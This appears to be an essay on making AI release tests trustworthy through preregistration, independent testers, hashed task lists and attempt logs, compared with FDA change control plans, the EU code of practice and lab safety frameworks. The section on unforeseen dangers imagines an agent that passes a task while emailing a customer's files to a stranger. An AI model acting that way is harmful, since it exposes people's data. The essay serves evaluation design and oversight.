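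A time stamp proves when someone filed a plan, but not that they hadn't already seen the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by registering a plan for models that don't exist yet. After a pilot with 14 existing models, the researchers filed their datasets, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds on 25 March 2026. The plan applied to later releases, with Grok 4.20 as the first and main test, so nobody could have run that analysis before the filing date. A company can't prove this in quite the same way for its own agent, because outsiders don't know when a version was ready. But if the outside tester writes or collects the task lists after the registration, the company can't have seen results on those tasks beforehand.

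Registration can also fail if the company files several plans and shows only the one that led to a release. A public registry that shows every plan prevents this. Sending every plan to the same outside party also works, and suits tests that a company can't safely publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological dangers, accepts either a public statement or a plan shared with a credible third party. At a minimum, it calls for the developer to state what results would have changed its conclusion.

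Outsiders also need a log of every test begun, including any that the company abandoned after a bad start. The tester can number each attempt before its first trial, so that any omission leaves a gap in the numbering. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes a study that followed similar rules in testing a system for generating written content. The researchers fixed the scoring and stopping criteria beforehand, limited the number of times they could modify the system, and kept all failed attempts. Once they had revealed the test data, they couldn't use it to tune a later version and then present the same data as fresh evidence.

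The log doesn't have to include the company's own development tests. The company can try version 3.2 on other tasks as often as it likes, because the formal attempt still starts at 1 and uses tasks the agent hasn't seen. The limit would no longer hold if the company had private access to the tester's lists.

For this reason the tester should hold the tasks and the results as well as the plan. During the test the company needs to know only whether to continue, release or block. Medical researchers use data monitoring committees for a similar purpose. The company also must not control the random order. The tester could publish a hash of each list of tasks at registration, then generate the order from public random numbers drawn later, such as lottery results. After the release decision, anyone who sees the list can confirm that it matches the hash and that the order follows from the public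 numbers.

The tester has to be free to publish an unwelcome result. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post because METR had received confidential information. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential material, and says it didn't change its conclusions because of the review. But it also points out that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from sharing conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A contract for the release gate could avoid part of this problem by letting the tester publish the plan, the number of attempts and the verdicts without the company's approval.

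Even careful testers sometimes have to depart from the plan, and reporting each departure lets readers judge whether it matters. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered test of whether language models leave out important medical information, includes a table comparing the registered analyses with those actually run. The registered plan for one test, which checked six models for a high level of harmful omission, was to average the scores for each scenario and exclude empty answers. The researchers instead analysed individual answers and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a score of 4. Under the registered method, five models met the criterion and GPT-5.2 did not (its p-value was 0.08). Readers can therefore see that the conclusion about GPT-5.2 depends on an unregistered choice, though treating an empty answer as a serious omission may well be sensible.

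A plan can include rules for foreseeable departures. The registered plan for a study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) named the machine, graphics card and driver that would run the models. It allowed the researchers to change the card and driver once before the first run of the replication, which they did, and required them to stop if another change came later.

### The FDA's plans for changing medical AI

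The closest official equivalent of the release gate is in medical device regulation. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the updates it intends to make to an AI-enabled device and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application for each one. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

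The December 2024 edition calls for the study design, performance measures, acceptance criteria and statistical tests for each planned change. The manufacturer should keep the test data separate from the development data, and compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. Comparing a version only with its immediate predecessor can let quality slip, as the simulations of gradual decline showed. The August 2025 edition also calls for study designs, acceptance criteria and statistical plans, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

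These recommendations aren't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. According to FDA (2024) guidance, departing from one would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new application. No registry of AI evaluations has comparable powers.

The manufacturer chooses the thresholds and the sample size, subject to the agency's review. The guidance's section on performance evaluation contains no explicit request for a stopping rule, though a good statistical plan would include one.

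Its rule on retests is looser than clause 9. If an update fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't make the change. But according to the FDA, the manufacturer may test again if a root cause analysis shows that the failure was unrelated to the specifics of the plan. This is sensible if a scanner broke, but manufacturers have a reason to look for outside causes only when an update fails. Suppose a bad update has a 5% chance of passing each test, and the manufacturer finds an outside cause for half the failures and retests once. The update's chance of passing rises to 7.4%. Clause 7 reduces this problem by having reviewers decide whether a run is void before they know how the agent did.

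Reusing the test data would add to the problem. RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, notes that in its earlier draft the agency asked manufacturers who planned to reuse test data how they would keep what they learned from biasing later results.

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers who sign it must define measurable levels of risk, allow a safety margin, and release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also report how they scored their evaluations.

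The Code sets no sample size or stopping rule, but it requires evaluations to have "internal validity". The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the text, lists large enough samples and measures of statistical significance and power as examples of ways to show this validity.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose how much risk to accept, but must define it beforehand so that they can't adjust it when deciding whether to deploy. This constrains developers, but less than fixing the threshold before collecting data would. A developer must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The Code suggests 20 business days as a suitable time for most evaluations. A developer that confirmed its framework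 at the last permitted moment could therefore already have seen many of the results.

If a developer judges the risks unacceptable, the European Commission's Code requires it to add safeguards and reassess the risks. The Code sets no limit on the number of rounds and no overall error rate across them. In most cases it also requires outside evaluators, who must be financially independent of the developer and free to reach their own conclusions.

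### Laboratory frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), all three define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls.

A capability threshold covers part of clause 2. It describes what would be unacceptable, but an evaluator still needs to know what score, on how many tasks, would show that a model is below it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that industry thresholds often leave unclear whether they apply to the model alone or to a particular user working with it. A model that can't help a novice attack a well-defended target might still help an expert. The paper also criticises frameworks that compare new models with existing AI systems, because such comparisons can gradually make a higher level of danger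 seem normal.

Evaluating a model for release can still take a lot of judgement. METR doesn't believe that GPT-5.6 Sol meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Its own measurement wasn't robust, so it based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may be sound, but nobody can calculate its error rate.

There is no well-known example of a laboratory publishing a sample size and a stopping rule before it tests a frontier model for release, in a framework or a system card (the report that accompanies a new model). Laboratories may have such rules internally, but outsiders can't tell whether they follow them.

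| Practice | Thresholds set beforehand | Sample size | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Yes, subject to FDA review | Left to the manufacturer's statistical plan | Not requested by name |
| EU code of practice | Yes, but possibly after testing has begun | None set | None set |
| Laboratory frameworks | Yes, for capabilities, though often imprecise | No well-known public example | No well-known public example |

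### Dangers that nobody foresaw

Suppose at trial 30 the agent finishes its task correctly but also emails a customer's files to a stranger. Nobody thought of this when writing the scoring criteria, so the run counts as a pass and raises the ratio. A company that looked only at the ratio could release an agent it knew to be dangerous.

This is a good argument against a plan that forces a release, but the specimen plan doesn't force one. Under clause 10, the tester can block the agent at once, without rescoring the run or proving that the leak is common, and the block can't raise the false-release rate. Looking for surprises is compatible with a strict test. The EU Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour as well as evaluations of known risks.

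The drawback is that the 10% limit on false blocks no longer covers every reason for blocking. A nervous manager or a hostile tester could keep a good agent off the market by raising one worry after another. The written reason helps because other people can examine it. The company can then turn the worry into a test with its own hypotheses, such as whether the agent leaks files in at least 1% of tasks, and run it on new data. If a repaired agent has to pass both tests, the company doesn't have to divide the 5% between them, because an agent that is unacceptable on either count still has to pass the test designed to catch it.

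Sometimes the developer doesn't yet know what threshold to set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, in which the company deliberately avoided "prespecifying particular thresholds" for some capabilities it considered potentially serious, planning to keep assessing the risks and set thresholds later. An arbitrary threshold might be worse than none, but the developer can study the danger first, then fix a threshold, and then run a strict test on new data. If it has to decide on a release before running that test, it is relying on expert judgement and shouldn't present the decision as a test result.

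The plan can also look too strict after a block if the company finds that the scoring criteria for some tasks were wrong and the agent's work was correct. If it reviews only the failures, every correction will favour the agent. A fair review would have to include the passes too, and be done by people who don't know which runs passed. It is simpler to let the block stand, correct the criteria for the unused list without looking at how the agent does on it, and make the second attempt.
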